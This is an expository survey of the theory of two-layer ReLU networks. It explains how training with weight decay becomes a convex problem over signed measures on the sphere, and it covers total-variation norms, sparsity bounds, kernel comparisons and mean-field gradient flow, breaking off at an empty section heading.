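# Training two-layer ReLU networks as convex optimisation over measures on the sphere, and what it says about implicit bias

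## Two-layer ReLU networks, weight decay and measures

A two-layer ReLU network is the simplest neural network that can represent nonlinear functions. It adds up the outputs of many neurons, each of which outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and increases linearly with distance from the hyperplane on the other. Networks in commercial use are far deeper, but theorists still spend much effort on this one because its training is already hard to analyse, for two reasons. The training error is not a convex function of the weights, and once the network is large enough, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly.

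Since 2005, researchers have also described these networks as positive and negative mass on a sphere. Training is then a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one. The description also assigns each function a norm. Many networks can fit the data perfectly, and researchers use this norm to study which of them training reaches. In some cases they can prove the answer.

### The network and the training loss

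A neuron multiplies each coordinate of its input vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function $\max(0,z)$. A network with $m$ neurons computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

where $w_j$ is the vector of input weights of neuron $j$ and the number $a_j$ is its output weight. Neurons usually also have a bias, a constant added before the ReLU, which moves the kink away from the origin. A standard trick absorbs it: append a constant 1 to every input, and the last coordinate of $w_j$ does the work of the bias. The dimension $d$ counts that constant, so for a single real input the network receives the vector $(x,1)$ and $d=2$.

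The training data are $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. For regression the usual loss is the squared error, $\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, which is zero exactly when the network interpolates the data, meaning $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$. If the inputs are distinct, $n$ neurons are enough to interpolate. We can choose a direction along which the inputs have distinct positions, number them in that order, and let neuron $i$ switch on just before the $i$-th point. We then set the output weights in the same order, so that each new neuron corrects the error at its own point without changing the output at earlier points.

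The running example has two training points, $x=-1$ and $x=1$, both with label 1. One neuron with $a=1$ and $w=(0,1)$ gives the constant function 1, which interpolates the data. Two neurons with $a=1$ and weights $w=(1,0)$ and $w=(-1,0)$ give $|x|$, which also interpolates, as does every mixture $t|x|+(1-t)$.

Most training runs also penalise large weights, by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2\right)$$

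to the loss. This is weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The name describes the effect on gradient descent, the algorithm that repeatedly moves all weights a small step against the gradient: with the penalty in place, each step also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, point out that penalty and shrinkage are the same thing only for gradient descent and its stochastic version. For newer optimisers such as Adam they can lead to different training paths.

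Much of the theory replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. The vector $\theta$ of all weights then follows the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla F(\theta)$, where $F$ is the loss with any penalty included. (The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so careful papers allow any slope between 0 and 1 there and call the result subgradient flow.) *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) uses this flow to study networks with one real input and weight decay on all parameters. The flow is easier to analyse than gradient descent but leaves out any effect of the step size, so Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse finite steps directly in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*.

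### Why the loss is not convex in the weights

A function $F$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

$$F(t\theta+(1-t)\theta')\le t\,F(\theta)+(1-t)\,F(\theta')\quad\text{for } 0\le t\le 1.$$

Every point on the line segment between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is at least as good as the worse of the two. So every local minimum is global, and an algorithm that finds no downhill direction has reached a global minimum.

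The loss is not convex in the weights, even with one neuron and one training point. Suppose the neuron has no bias and the point is $x=1$ with label 1, so that the network outputs $a\max(0,w)$. The weights $(a,w)=(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both output 1. Their average, $(5.05,\,5.05)$, outputs about 25.5, which raises the squared loss from 0 to about 300. This increase grows without limit as the pairs become more lopsided, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves the same for deeper networks whose last two layers can be rescaled against each other in this way. Zeger and Pilanci note in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* that the non-convexity arises because the inner weights are multiplied by the outer weights. If all the $w_j$ are fixed, the loss is convex in the $a_j$, because the network is then a linear model.

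Weight decay penalises lopsided pairs, but it doesn't restore convexity. Swapping the two neurons in the earlier network for $|x|$ gives a different point in weight space but the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry for permutations of the neurons in a hidden layer. Both versions interpolate the data at $x=\pm1$, and both have penalty $2\lambda$. Averaging their weights gives each neuron $a=1$ and $w=(0,0)$, so the network outputs zero everywhere, with squared loss 1 and penalty $\lambda$. The objective at this midpoint is $1+\lambda$, which is greater than the $2\lambda$ at both ends for any $\lambda<1$.

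How much this matters in practice depends on the width of the networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averages of separately trained networks, taken without reordering neurons, improve steadily as the networks get wider, until they match the originals.

A third pair, $(a,w)$ and $(-a,-w)$, needs more care. If the neuron were linear, with output $a\,(w\cdot x)$, the two would compute the same function but their average would be zero, so convexity would fail again. With a ReLU they compute different functions. The neuron $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$ is active on one side of the hyperplane $w\cdot x=0$ and $-a\max(0,-w\cdot x)$ on the other, and their sum is the linear function $a\,(w\cdot x)$. So $w$ and $-w$ must be treated as separate directions, and a description of ReLU networks needs the whole sphere of directions.

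### From a list of neurons to a measure

The averages fail because they pair neurons by an arbitrary numbering and depend on an equally arbitrary split of each neuron's strength between $a$ and $w$. A better description of the network omits both the numbering and the split.

For any non-zero $w$, write $u=w/\|w\|$ for its direction, a point on the unit sphere. Since a positive factor passes straight through the ReLU,

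$$a\max(0,w\cdot x)=a\|w\|\,\max(0,u\cdot x).$$

A neuron is thus an amount, $a\|w\|$, placed at a direction $u$. For a fixed $u$, the pairs $(a,\|w\|) = (10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both give the amount 1. A network is a collection of such amounts, and their order doesn't matter.

A signed measure $\mu$ on the sphere assigns each region a number, its positive mass minus its negative mass, and the numbers of disjoint regions add up. A single point with non-zero mass is called an atom. A finite network is a measure made of finitely many atoms, one for each direction that its neurons use. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012) work with the same kind of object in imaging and compare it to idealised stars, points of different brightness in a dark sky.

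Mass need not sit in atoms. It can also spread over the sphere with a density, and then an integral replaces the sum over neurons:

$$f_\mu(x)=\int_{\mathbb S^{d-1}}\max(0,u\cdot x)\,d\mu(u).$$

With $d=2$ the sphere is a circle. The network for $|x|$ has one unit of mass at $(1,0)$ and one at $(-1,0)$. The constant function 1 has one unit at $(0,1)$. Mass spread evenly around the circle gives a multiple of $\sqrt{x^2+1}$, a smooth function that no finite ReLU network can reproduce exactly. With density $1/(2\sqrt2)$ per radian, this function also passes through both training points.

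The function $f_\mu(x)$ is linear in $\mu$, so averaging two measures averages the functions they represent. A loss that is convex in the predictions, such as the squared error, is therefore convex in $\mu$. The two orderings of the network for $|x|$ are the same measure, so averaging them changes nothing. The average of the measures for $|x|$ and for the constant $1$ has mass $\frac12$ at each of three points and represents $\frac12|x|+\frac12$, which interpolates the data. This average has three atoms, although the original networks had only one and two neurons. Convexity therefore requires removing the limit on the number of neurons, and the space of all measures on a sphere has infinitely many dimensions.

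### The total-variation norm

The size of a measure is its total-variation norm, written $\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$: the total positive mass plus the total negative mass, with the sign of the latter dropped. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, use the equivalent definition

$$\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}=\sup\left\{\int\varphi\,d\mu \;:\; \varphi \text{ continuous},\ |\varphi|\le 1\right\}.$$

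The best $\varphi$ is close to $+1$ where the mass is positive and close to $-1$ where it is negative, so the integral adds up the absolute values of the mass. For a finite network with distinct unit directions, the norm is $\sum_j|a_j|$. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, contrasts this sum with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with output weight 0.1 each have total mass 1, while one neuron with output weight 5 has total mass 5.

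Different measures can represent the same function. For example, $x+1$ can be written with mass $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ at the two opposite directions $\pm(1,1)/\sqrt2$, for a total absolute mass of about 2.83. It can also be written with mass 1 at east, $-1$ at west and 1 at north, for a total of 3. The smallest total absolute mass of any representation is the function's variation norm. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization* (2021) makes the related point that the goal with networks is to find the function, and the measure is only a means to it.

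*Super-resolution on the Sphere using Convex Optimization* (2014) warns against confusing the total-variation norm of a measure with the total variation of a function, which is the total amount by which the function goes up and down. For networks with one real input, the literature often uses the total variation of the slope $f'$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes of slope at the kinks. For $|x|$, this and the norm of the measure both equal 2. For the constant 1, the measure has mass 1, but the total variation of the slope is 0 because the slope never changes. A unit of mass at the direction $(1,-5)/\sqrt{26}$ gives a kink at $x=5$ where the slope changes by only about 0.2. Weight decay leads to the total variation of the slope when it leaves out the biases, as Parhi and Nowak (2023) do in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising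 the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include the biases, as the penalty above does, and get the total-variation norm on the sphere.

### Letters in the source papers

Throughout, $n$ is the number of training points, $d$ the input dimension including the constant, $m$ the number of neurons, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay and $\mu$ the measure. The original papers use different notation. Bach writes $k$ for the number of neurons, $\eta$ for the output weights and $v$ for the direction of a neuron, whereas Parhi and Nowak use $v$ for the output weight. Zeger and Pilanci write $\beta$ for the strength of weight decay, and Lai and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the spectrum of the data covariance.

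Constants also differ between papers. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) uses the same penalty factor $\lambda/2$ as above. Boursier and colleagues drop the half and average the squared errors over the data, so $n$ times their $\lambda$ equals the $\lambda$ above. If a paper's $d$ doesn't count the appended constant, the sphere is $\mathbb S^{d}$ instead of $\mathbb S^{d-1}$.

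### Explicit regularisation and implicit bias

The constant function, the V-shaped $|x|$ and the smooth bowl all fit the two training points exactly but differ between and beyond those points, so choosing among them requires a criterion other than fit to the data.

Weight decay does so through a term in the loss, which is called explicit regularisation. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) proves that minimising with weight decay is equivalent to minimising with a total-variation penalty. The penalty is therefore $\lambda$ times the total mass, which gives $\lambda$ for the constant and $2\lambda$ for $|x|$. The bowl has mass $\pi/\sqrt2$, about 2.2, so its penalty is the largest of the three. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the optimal networks approach a minimum-norm interpolator, a function that fits the data exactly with the least norm, which here is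 the constant. A neuron with a unit direction and output weight 1 contributes at most 2 to the sum of the two predictions, and only the direction due north reaches 2. The predictions must sum to 2, so the total mass is at least 1, and only the constant fits the data with mass 1.

Now set $\lambda=0$. All three functions have zero loss, so the objective is the same for each. Gradient flow that starts at the network for $|x|$ stays there because the gradient is zero, and the same holds for the constant. From any other start, the outcome depends on the initial weights and the path they take. Implicit bias is the tendency of an algorithm to reach some fitting solutions rather than others without a penalty that favours them. Oliveira and Savazzi (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations*, also distinguish implicit bias from explicit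 regularisation and add that the two can lead to different solutions on the same problem.

In linear regression, every gradient of the squared loss is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs. That span contains exactly one weight vector that interpolates the data, and it has the smallest Euclidean norm of all interpolating vectors. Gradient descent therefore finds this vector even though the loss does not penalise the norm.

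The argument gives a much weaker result for a ReLU network. Each $w_j$ still moves only within the span of the training inputs, but in the two-point example the inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ span the whole plane, so this restriction excludes nothing. Boursier and Flammarion cite several theorems in which gradient descent without a penalty favours a small variation norm, and several counterexamples in which it favours something else.

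## Weight decay becomes a penalty on a measure (2005–2017)

In the early 2000s, the usual way to train a neural network was to fix the number of neurons and search for weights with a low training error. Critics saw the lack of convexity as a major drawback, since the search could end in a poor local minimum. In practice, though, large networks seemed to reach about the same error from any random starting weights. In *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues did not prove or disprove this, but their attempt to do so led them to a convex description of training.

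### All neurons at once

Bengio and colleagues proposed putting every possible neuron into the network from the start. Every setting of the input weights is then already present, so training only has to learn the output weights. With the input weights fixed, the loss is convex in the output weights. They added an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the output weights' absolute values. This penalty is also convex, so the sum of the loss and the penalty is convex too. The rest of their analysis depends on this lemma, which they called trivial.

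The $\ell_1$ penalty also makes the solution usable. It adds $\lambda$ to the objective per unit of output weight, even near zero, so a neuron that lowers the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit keeps an output weight of exactly zero. A squared penalty adds almost nothing near zero, so every slightly useful neuron would get some weight. For the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$ with labels $\pm1$, the paper proves that at most $n+1$ neurons need non-zero output weights. Its neurons use a sign function or a tanh, whereas later work uses the ReLU.

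The paper also gives an algorithm that builds the network one neuron at a time:

1. Start with a single constant neuron.
2. At each training point, compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction.
3. Find the neuron whose outputs on the training points correlate most strongly with those derivatives, where correlation means the sum of the products.
4. If the correlation is below $\lambda$, stop. Otherwise add the neuron, optimise all the output weights again and return to step 2.

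When the algorithm stops, no neuron would lower the loss by more than it would raise the penalty. Because the problem is convex, this proves that the current network is globally optimal, even though the algorithm has visited only a few of the possible neurons.

Step 3 is difficult because, for sign neurons, it requires finding the linear classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is NP-hard when the input dimension can grow. With two inputs, an exhaustive search takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Bengio and colleagues also tried a faster substitute, a linear classifier trained with a weighted hinge loss, but on a toy problem it did not reliably come close to the optimum. Results improved when they also adjusted the input weights of existing neurons by gradient steps, although they could check this only in two dimensions. These adjustments fit within the convex problem, they argued,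 because changing a neuron's input weights from $v$ to $v'$ moves its output weight from one variable to another.

### Why finitely many atoms are enough

A sum over neurons works for a countable list, but the sphere has uncountably many directions. In *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007) replaced the list of output weights with a measure and proved that the $\ell_1$-penalised problem still has sparse solutions.

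The reason is that the loss depends on the network only through its $n$ predictions on the training data. A direction $u$ therefore matters only through the vector

$$\Phi(u)=\big(\max(0,u\cdot x_1),\dots,\max(0,u\cdot x_n)\big)\in\mathbb R^n.$$

If a measure has total mass $R$, its vector of predictions is $R$ times a weighted average of vectors $\pm\Phi(u)$, with the minus sign for negative mass. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average in $\mathbb R^n$ is also a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of these vectors. So some measure with at most $n+1$ atoms and total mass at most $R$ gives the same predictions, and its objective is no higher.

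One more atom can be removed. Let $\phi_i$ be the $n+1$ signed vectors and $c_i>0$ their masses. Since $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, there are numbers $b_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i b_i\phi_i=0$. Flipping all their signs if necessary, we can assume $\sum_i b_i\ge 0$. If we replace each $c_i$ by $c_i-t\,b_i$ and increase $t$ from zero, the predictions stay the same and the total mass does not grow. At least one $b_i$ is positive, so eventually some mass reaches zero and its atom disappears.

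In the two-point example, with $x=\pm1$ and both labels 1, the function $\frac12|x|+\frac12$ has mass $\frac12$ at each of east, west and north. On the inputs $-1$ and $1$, these three neurons output $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first two vectors add up to the third, so we can take $b=(1,1,-1)$. At $t=\frac12$ the atoms at east and west vanish and north has mass 1, so the total mass has fallen from $1.5$ to $1$. The function is now the constant 1, which agrees with the original function at the training points but differs from it between them.

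This also explains why some papers give a bound of $n$ atoms and others $n+1$. Using Carathéodory's theorem to preserve the $n$ predictions and the total mass gives a bound of $n+1$. Training only requires that the mass not increase, which lowers the bound to $n$. Bach gets $n$ from a version of the theorem for cones, and Del Grande and colleagues also give $n$. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, cite Rosset and colleagues for $n+1$ but use $n$ elsewhere in the same section. No smaller bound holds in general. If the two labels in the example are $1$ and $-1$, one neuron can't fit them, because all its non-zero outputs have the same sign.

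The argument shows only that a sparse solution exists. It does not rule out other optimal measures with more atoms or with mass spread along an arc. Proofs that exclude these for ReLU networks came only in the 2020s.

### From squared weights to total mass

The early convex networks penalised only the output weights, whereas weight decay penalises the squares of all the weights. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) showed that the two penalties lead to the same optimisation problem for ReLU networks, a result prompted by an experiment.

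Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with no penalty in the loss. On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as the width increased further. Under the standard view at the time, that the number of weights determines how easily a network overfits, it should have risen.

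Wider networks might have lower test error because they can represent the true labels better. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network with 4 neurons on MNIST (16 on CIFAR-10) and replaced every label with that network's answer, so that a small network could fit the new labels exactly. The test error still fell with width, both with these labels and after they randomly changed 5% of them. They suspected that the optimiser was keeping some norm of the weights small, and asked what a norm penalty on a very wide network would do.

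The answer starts from a symmetry. A positive factor passes through the ReLU, so for any $c>0$ the neurons $(a,w)$ and $(a/c,\,cw)$ compute the same function. Their weight decay differs, however. Leaving out the factor $\lambda$, it is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a^2}{c^2}+c^2\|w\|^2\right)=|a|\,\|w\|+\frac12\left(\frac{|a|}{c}-c\|w\|\right)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative and vanishes when $c=\sqrt{|a|/\|w\|}$, so the smallest possible penalty for the neuron is $|a|\,\|w\|$. For example, if $a=4$ and $\|w\|=1$, the penalty is $\frac12(16+1)=8.5$. Rescaling with $c=2$ gives $a=2$ and $\|w\|=2$, which lowers the penalty to $\frac12(4+4)=4$, equal to $|a|\,\|w\|$. Rescaling with $c=4$ instead gives $a=1$ and $\|w\|=4$, and the penalty is 8.5 again.

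At a minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron must therefore satisfy $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$, because otherwise rescaling its weights would lower the penalty without changing the unpenalised loss. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-Valued Variation Spaces and Width Bounds for DNNs*, state the same balance for ReLU neurons in networks of any depth and cite a 1998 paper by Grandvalet as an early source.

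Since the scales don't affect the function, we can minimise over them first. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{a_j,\,w_j}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^m|a_j|\,\|w_j\|.$$

In the measure, neuron $j$ has mass $\alpha_j=a_j\|w_j\|$, so its penalty is $\lambda|\alpha_j|$. A squared penalty on the weights therefore becomes an absolute-value penalty on the mass. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call this the "ridge–lasso duality", after the statisticians' names for regression with squared and absolute penalties.

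Several neurons may have the same direction. Two with amounts 2 and 2 cost as much as one with amount 4, so weight decay is indifferent between them, and the measure has a single atom in either case. Amounts of 3 and $-1$ would cost $4\lambda$ for a net amount of 2, so an optimal network has no such pair. The sum of the $|\alpha_j|$ is then the total-variation norm. Once we drop the limit on the number of neurons, the problem is

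$$\min_{\mu}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_\mu(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all signed measures on the sphere. It is convex, and Del Grande and colleagues study it in exactly this form in 2026.

### When a finite network reaches the same optimum

Every finite network is a measure, so no width can do better than the best measure. Let $m^*$ be the smallest number of atoms in any optimal measure. An optimal measure with $m^*$ atoms can be converted into a network by replacing each atom of mass $\alpha$ at direction $u$ with a balanced neuron that has $|a|=\sqrt{|\alpha|}$ and $w=\sqrt{|\alpha|}\,u$, where $a$ has the sign of $\alpha$. This network has the same predictions and the same penalty, so the minimum over networks equals the minimum over measures at every width $m\ge m^*$. Since $m^*\le n$, a width of $n$ is always enough. Neyshabur and colleagues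 require more than $n$ neurons because they use the bound of $n+1$ atoms.

Often far fewer will do. In the two-point example with $\lambda=0.2$, the best measure is a single atom of mass 0.9 at north, so the optimal network has one neuron and outputs 0.9 everywhere. The squared loss is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19, slightly better than the 0.2 it costs to fit the labels exactly. The stopping test of Bengio and colleagues confirms that this is optimal. Both residuals are 0.1, and the correlation of a unit-direction neuron with them,

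$$0.1\max(0,u\cdot x_1)+0.1\max(0,u\cdot x_2),$$

is at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 only at north, where the atom is. Divided by $\lambda$, this function of $u$ is a dual certificate: it has a maximum of 1, reaches it at the atom and so proves the measure optimal.

The training problem for a network of width $n$ has the same minimum value as the convex problem, but it is still non-convex in the weights and can have local minima that are not global.

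### Variation norm and kernel norm

Researchers could already handle infinitely many neurons by fixing the input weights at random, training only the output weights and penalising their squares. Bach compares this approach with a penalty on total mass in a paper that first appeared in the same month as that of Neyshabur and colleagues and had a journal version by 2017.

Let $\tau$ be the uniform probability distribution on the sphere, and write a function with a density $p$:

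$$f(x)=\int \max(0,u\cdot x)\,p(u)\,d\tau(u).$$

The variation norm is the smallest value of $\int|p|\,d\tau$ over all such densities, or the limit of such values if the best measure has atoms. The kernel norm is the smallest value of $\big(\int p^2\,d\tau\big)^{1/2}$. The kernel norm is at least as large as the variation norm, because the average of $|p|$ can't exceed its root mean square.

A single neuron has variation norm at most 1, but in general its kernel norm is infinite. The neuron can be approximated by spreading one unit of mass evenly over a small patch of the sphere around its direction. If the patch covers a hundredth of the sphere, the density there is 100, so $\int|p|\,d\tau=1$ while $\int p^2\,d\tau=100$, whose square root is 10. With a patch a hundred times smaller, the first integral is still 1 but the root is 100, and the root grows without bound as the patch shrinks to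 a point.

In return, the kernel norm is much easier to compute with. Everything depends on the kernel

$$k(x,x')=\int\max(0,u\cdot x)\max(0,u\cdot x')\,d\tau(u)=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi d}\big((\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. The solution is always a combination of the $n$ functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$, which the data determine in advance, so training only has to find $n$ coefficients. Under the variation norm a solution also needs at most $n$ functions, but these are neurons whose directions nobody knows beforehand.

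For the two-point example, the interpolator with the least kernel norm is a multiple of $k(\cdot,x_1)+k(\cdot,x_2)$. It is smooth and bowl-shaped, dipping to about 0.81 at $x=0$. The interpolator with the least variation norm is the constant 1.

### Functions that depend on few directions

The difference matters most in high dimensions. If the target depends on the input only through one projection, $f(x)=g(v\cdot x)$ for some unknown $v$, a measure can put all its mass on the circle of directions in the plane of $v$ and the bias axis. This circle has zero area on a higher-dimensional sphere, so a density can't concentrate on it. The mass that the measure needs depends on $g$ and on the range of $v\cdot x$, but not on the input dimension.

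Bach compares the variation norm and the kernel norm by how smooth a function must be for each to be finite. For the ReLU and a function of one projection, two bounded derivatives are enough for a finite variation norm in any dimension, but the number needed for a finite kernel norm grows with the dimension. With 20 real inputs, Bach's sufficient condition for a finite kernel norm is 12 bounded derivatives, and some functions of a single projection on the sphere have 11 derivatives and still an infinite kernel norm. The norms differ even for linear functions. The function $v\cdot x$, with $v$ of length 1, is the difference of two opposite neurons, so its variation norm is at most 2, whereas its kernel norm grows like $\sqrt d$.

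Bach uses these norms to bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained function does on new data than the best possible one. He fits the data subject to a limit $\delta$ on the variation norm. For the ReLU, with bounded inputs and a loss that doesn't change too steeply, the expected value of the largest gap between training loss and true loss over all functions within this limit is at most of order $\delta/\sqrt n$. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons. The excess risk also depends on how large $\delta$ must be to approximate the target. The resulting rates, without constants, logarithms and factors that depend polynomially on the dimension, are as follows.

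| Target function | Bound with variation norm | Bound with kernel norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plus a constant | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Network with a few ReLU neurons | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ |
| Sum of a few functions, each of one projection | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ |
| Function of an $s$-dimensional projection | $n^{-1/(s+3)}$ | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ |
| Any function with bounded slope | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ |

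With 20 real inputs, $d=21$. For a function of one projection, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data under the variation norm and $2^{23}$ (about eight million) times as much under the kernel norm. Neither norm helps if the target lacks this structure.

The bounds in the table are all upper bounds, so they alone do not prove that kernel methods must do badly. Wang and Lin come closer to proving this. They show that, for targets in a class that resembles the functions of finite variation norm, networks with random input weights suffer from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the data they need grows exponentially with the dimension. A network that minimises the loss with a form of weight decay avoids this problem. One part of its error bound grows with the width at first but levels off at about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. This fits the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, in which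 extra neurons did no harm, although most of those experiments had no weight decay. The theorem also assumes that training has found a global minimum.

### Adding one neuron is hard

To find that minimum, Bach turns to the conditional-gradient method, also known as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It minimises a smooth convex loss over all functions with variation norm at most $\delta$. At each step it replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current function $f_t$. A linear objective over this set always has a minimiser that consists of a single neuron with mass $\delta$ or $-\delta$. With $g_i$ for the negative derivative of the loss at the $i$-th prediction (for the squared loss, the residual $y_i-f_t(x_i)$), the direction of that neuron maximises

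$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\right|.$$

The algorithm then mixes the new neuron into the network, $f_{t+1}=(1-\rho_t)f_t+\rho_t\,(\pm\delta)\max(0,u\cdot x)$, with $\rho_t=2/(t+1)$ or whatever value between 0 and 1 lowers the loss most. After $t$ steps the loss is within a constant times $\delta^2/t$ of the optimum. In the two-point example with $\delta=1$, the algorithm starts from the zero function, so both residuals equal 1. The best direction is north, and one step with the best $\rho_t$ reaches the constant function 1.

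Few steps are therefore needed, but each requires a non-convex search over the sphere, the same obstacle that Bengio and colleagues met with sign neurons. Bach describes the ReLU search geometrically. The points with positive $g_i$ generate a polytope, the set of all sums $\sum_i b_i g_i x_i$ with $0\le b_i\le1$, and the points with negative $g_i$ likewise generate another from $|g_i|$. The search amounts to finding the point of either polytope that lies farthest from the other polytope. The new neuron's direction is along the line from that point to the nearest point of the other polytope. This search is still NP-hard in general, and so is finding a neuron within a constant factor of the best one.

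Sampling doesn't avoid the problem. Random directions approximate the kernel norm with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ neurons. The same approach can be used for the variation norm, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the output weights, but a good approximation generally takes a number of directions exponential in $d$. Bach also tried convex relaxations of the search, but found none tight enough to keep the error bounds.

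The hardness result applies to one step of one method, with arbitrary values of $g_i$. It doesn't show that every algorithm with the same statistical guarantees must be slow, a question Bach left open. Pilanci and Ergen later avoided the search over neurons with an exact convex program of finite size.

By 2017, training a wide enough network with weight decay could be described as a convex problem, and the theory explained why its solutions could generalise well. But there was no efficient general algorithm for solving the problem, and nobody had connected it to gradient descent. Neyshabur and colleagues had only conjectured that ordinary training favours small norms.

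The convexity alone doesn't help gradient descent much. It ensures that the objective falls along the straight line from any non-optimal measure to an optimal one, but following that line usually means placing new mass at directions where the network has no neuron. Gradient descent on the weights can only rotate existing neurons and change their masses. As *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* recounts, the first general guarantee, from 2018, concerns networks of infinite width whose initial neurons are sufficiently diverse.

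## Gradient descent on very wide networks as a flow of mass (from 2018)

Before 2018, theorists could prove that gradient descent finds a global minimum for a two-layer network only under restrictive assumptions. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that for an infinitely wide network, if the initial neurons cover all directions and gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum of the convex problem over measures.

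### Neurons as particles

To let the width $m$ grow without the output blowing up, we replace the sum over neurons by an average:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x),\qquad \text{with penalty}\quad \frac{\lambda}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^m\left(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2\right).$$

This is the ordinary network with all weights divided by $\sqrt m$. Each neuron contributes about $1/m$ of the output, but its weights still change substantially during training. Physicists call systems like this "mean field" systems, in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

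Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the neurons in the space of all weights $(a,w)$. A finite network has mass $1/m$ at each of its neurons, and in general

$$f_\rho(x)=\int a\max(0,w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w).$$

With residuals $r_i=y_i-f_\rho(x_i)$, the potential is

$$V_\rho(a,w)=-a\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\max(0,w\cdot x_i)+\frac\lambda2\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right).$$

It is the rate at which the training objective changes when we add a little mass at $(a,w)$. Under gradient flow, with time rescaled so that speeds don't shrink as $m$ grows, every neuron moves down the gradient of this potential:

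$$\frac{da}{dt}=\sum_i r_i\max(0,w\cdot x_i)-\lambda a,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=a\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0} r_i x_i-\lambda w.$$

The neurons affect each other only through the $n$ residuals. At any moment they all follow the negative gradient of the same function, which changes as they move.

Nothing in these equations requires a finite number of neurons. For a general distribution, conservation of mass gives

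$$\partial_t\rho_t=\operatorname{div}\left(\rho_t\nabla V_{\rho_t}\right),$$

which is a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that mass has to travel, under the cheapest plan, to turn one into the other. The flow is steepest descent with respect to this distance. Chizat and Bach prove that if the initial neurons approach a distribution $\rho_0$ as $m$ grows, for instance because we draw them independently from it, then the training paths of the finite networks approach the flow that starts at $\rho_0$. Three other papers of 2018 studied the same limit independently. The approximation is good over any fixed training time once the network is wide enough, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* notes that the available error bound grows exponentially with time.

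The objective is convex in the measure, but that isn't enough to determine where the flow ends up. The flow moves mass from place to place, and Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* that the objective is typically not convex along such paths. The standard convergence proofs for Wasserstein flows therefore don't apply.

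### The projection onto the sphere

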